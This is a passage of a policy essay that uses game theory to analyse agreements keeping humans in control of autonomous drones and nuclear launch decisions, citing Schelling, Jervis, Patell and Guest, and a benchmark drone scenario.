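A faulty autonomous drone may kill civilians or friendly soldiers, but it is very unlikely to destroy the country that launched it. The army that automates keeps the military advantage, while other people suffer most of the harm from its errors. This is the main difference from nuclear launch, and it is why the Prisoner's Dilemma fits drones better. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models reason about such games, includes a drone scenario with this structure, in which a defence minister gains a decisive edge by speeding up autonomous drones while a rival holds back, but both countries end up worse off if both speed up.

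The wording of a rule affects how tempting it is to break. If a rule requires a person to approve each specific target but lets the drone fly the rest of the way alone, armies keep most of the gain Ukraine has demonstrated. The Arms Control Association paper proposes a stricter rule: an autonomous weapon would deactivate itself whenever it lost radio contact with its operators. That would prevent some accidents near nuclear forces, but a jammer could disable a whole fleet. An army about to lose a battle would have a strong reason to remove the deactivation software, and its enemy would probably not know.

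Even the milder rule would need some way to detect breaches. A long war gives each side many later rounds in which to retaliate, but an army that fears a breakthrough this week gives those rounds little weight (a low *d*). Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, found it hard to imagine strong legal limits on drone fleets lasting more than a week into a conflict. False accusations would weaken restraint further.

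Even the Prisoner's Dilemma may be too optimistic a model, since it assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity for Ukraine. If automation on both sides helped the smaller army more, Ukraine might prefer mutual automation to a rule that both sides kept. Inspection could not then produce an agreement, because the two sides would have no common interest in restraint. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more generally that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Here, they are most useful for identifying what would have to be true for a rule to hold.

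States may still be able to agree to limit weapons that neither side needs, such as drones that their own operators cannot recall. They would have little temptation to cheat, so even weak detection might be enough. But McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia-Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. That is realistic for attacks on vehicles and equipment at the front, where speed and numbers matter most.

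### What an agreement adds if self-interest is enough

Even if nuclear launch is a Harmony game, in which each state will keep people in control without a treaty, an agreement can still be useful, partly because it settles what "keeping people in control" means. One government may think that an officer who confirms a computer's order satisfies the rule, while its rival regards that as automation.

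Schelling thought that unwritten limits last only if they are simple, and that an all-or-nothing rule holds better than one with degrees and exceptions. By that standard, a rule that a person must order every nuclear launch should hold better than one requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an enemy cannot tell from outside which level the other side has chosen.

A second benefit is reassurance, which matters once fear has turned the game into a Stag Hunt. How much a promise reassures depends on whether an insincere government would also have made it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will keep people in control, below the 50 percent it needs to do the same. If 90 percent of sincere governments and 80 percent of insincere ones would sign a pledge, a signature raises its estimate only to 43 percent. If the rival instead does something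 that 90 percent of sincere governments but only 20 percent of insincere ones would do, such as dismantling the rockets that could carry an automatic order, the estimate rises from 40 to 75 percent.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it very hard or impossible to break the promise later. Rebuilding a launch network so that warning computers have no connection to it would be a partial guarantee, because engineers could reconnect them but would need time to do it.

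Agreements also help lock in a policy at home. Officials can use a treaty to resist a contractor or a general who wants to automate one more step, and a legislature can build it into law, budgets and training. Patell and Guest describe how a public promise constrains a leader, who may be punished for breaking it. But they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

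There are real arguments against signing an agreement that nobody can verify. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a side that breaks an unverified ban gains an advantage over one that complies. Open societies may be at a disadvantage because journalists and legislators are more likely to expose their breaches. A treaty can also create false confidence, as the ban on biological weapons did while the Soviet Union was violating it. A written rule also gives governments something to accuse each other of breaking. Schelling suspected that restraint might be more persuasive if it visibly rested on the enemy's own interest rather than on a document or "a fiction of 'good faith'".

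These objections carry much less weight for nuclear launch than for drones. In a Harmony game, a government loses nothing by keeping its promise while its rival cheats, because automating too would have left it worse off. Its plans should still allow for the possibility that the rival is cheating. With drones, an army that keeps the rule while its enemy cheats could lose ground and soldiers. Daley notes that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint where none exists, and signing an agreement cannot create one either.

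### How self-interest can fail

Governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and their planners sometimes leave out the best outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. The author did not consider what would happen if neither did. A defence ministry that asks only whether its launch system will be slower than the enemy's could make the same mistake.

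Misperception can also persist because leaders assume a rival knows their intentions. If they regard their automatic system as purely defensive, they may take the rival's alarm as proof of bad faith, and the rival may then automate in reply. Regular talks between the officers who run the systems could correct this and cost less than inspections. But secrecy would limit what the officers could tell each other, and a government planning an attack would give the same reassurances as one that was not.

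Gradual automation is harder to guard against because nobody chooses between keeping people in control and removing them. Engineers let software filter the sensor data, then rank the options, then prepare the order in advance. Each change saves a little time and looks harmless compared with the one before. If ten successive upgrades each cut the time for human review by 10 percent, a review that once took ten minutes would take three and a half. The government would still be keeping its promise, but its leaders would never have compared the final system with the original. They would see the trend if they checked each system against a fixed minimum, such as enough time to hear from a separate sensor site, instead of against last year's system.

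The games also treat a state as one player who bears the results of its choices. A dictator who expects to lose power, and perhaps be killed, after any defeat may care little about what happens to the country afterwards. Such a leader would accept a larger risk of accidental war to reduce the risk of being overthrown or struck first. Battlefield commanders have a milder version of the same problem, since their superiors reward them for winning, while civilians suffer when a drone picks the wrong vehicle.

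Some leaders may want a war. Jervis observes that theories of accidental war tend to treat the two sides as interchangeable, although aggressive governments have started many wars on purpose. Even an aggressor has an interest in choosing when to attack, and an automatic launch system could take that choice away. But an aggressor will not reassure anyone, and its neighbours will want forces that can act faster.

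A government also can't make its successors see the payoffs as it does, and the next one may be more frightened or more reckless. Leaders who don't want to automate therefore have a reason to make automation slow and difficult while they are still in office. They could require separate authorisation from the legislature, physically disconnect the launch network, and train crews to refuse any order not given by a person.
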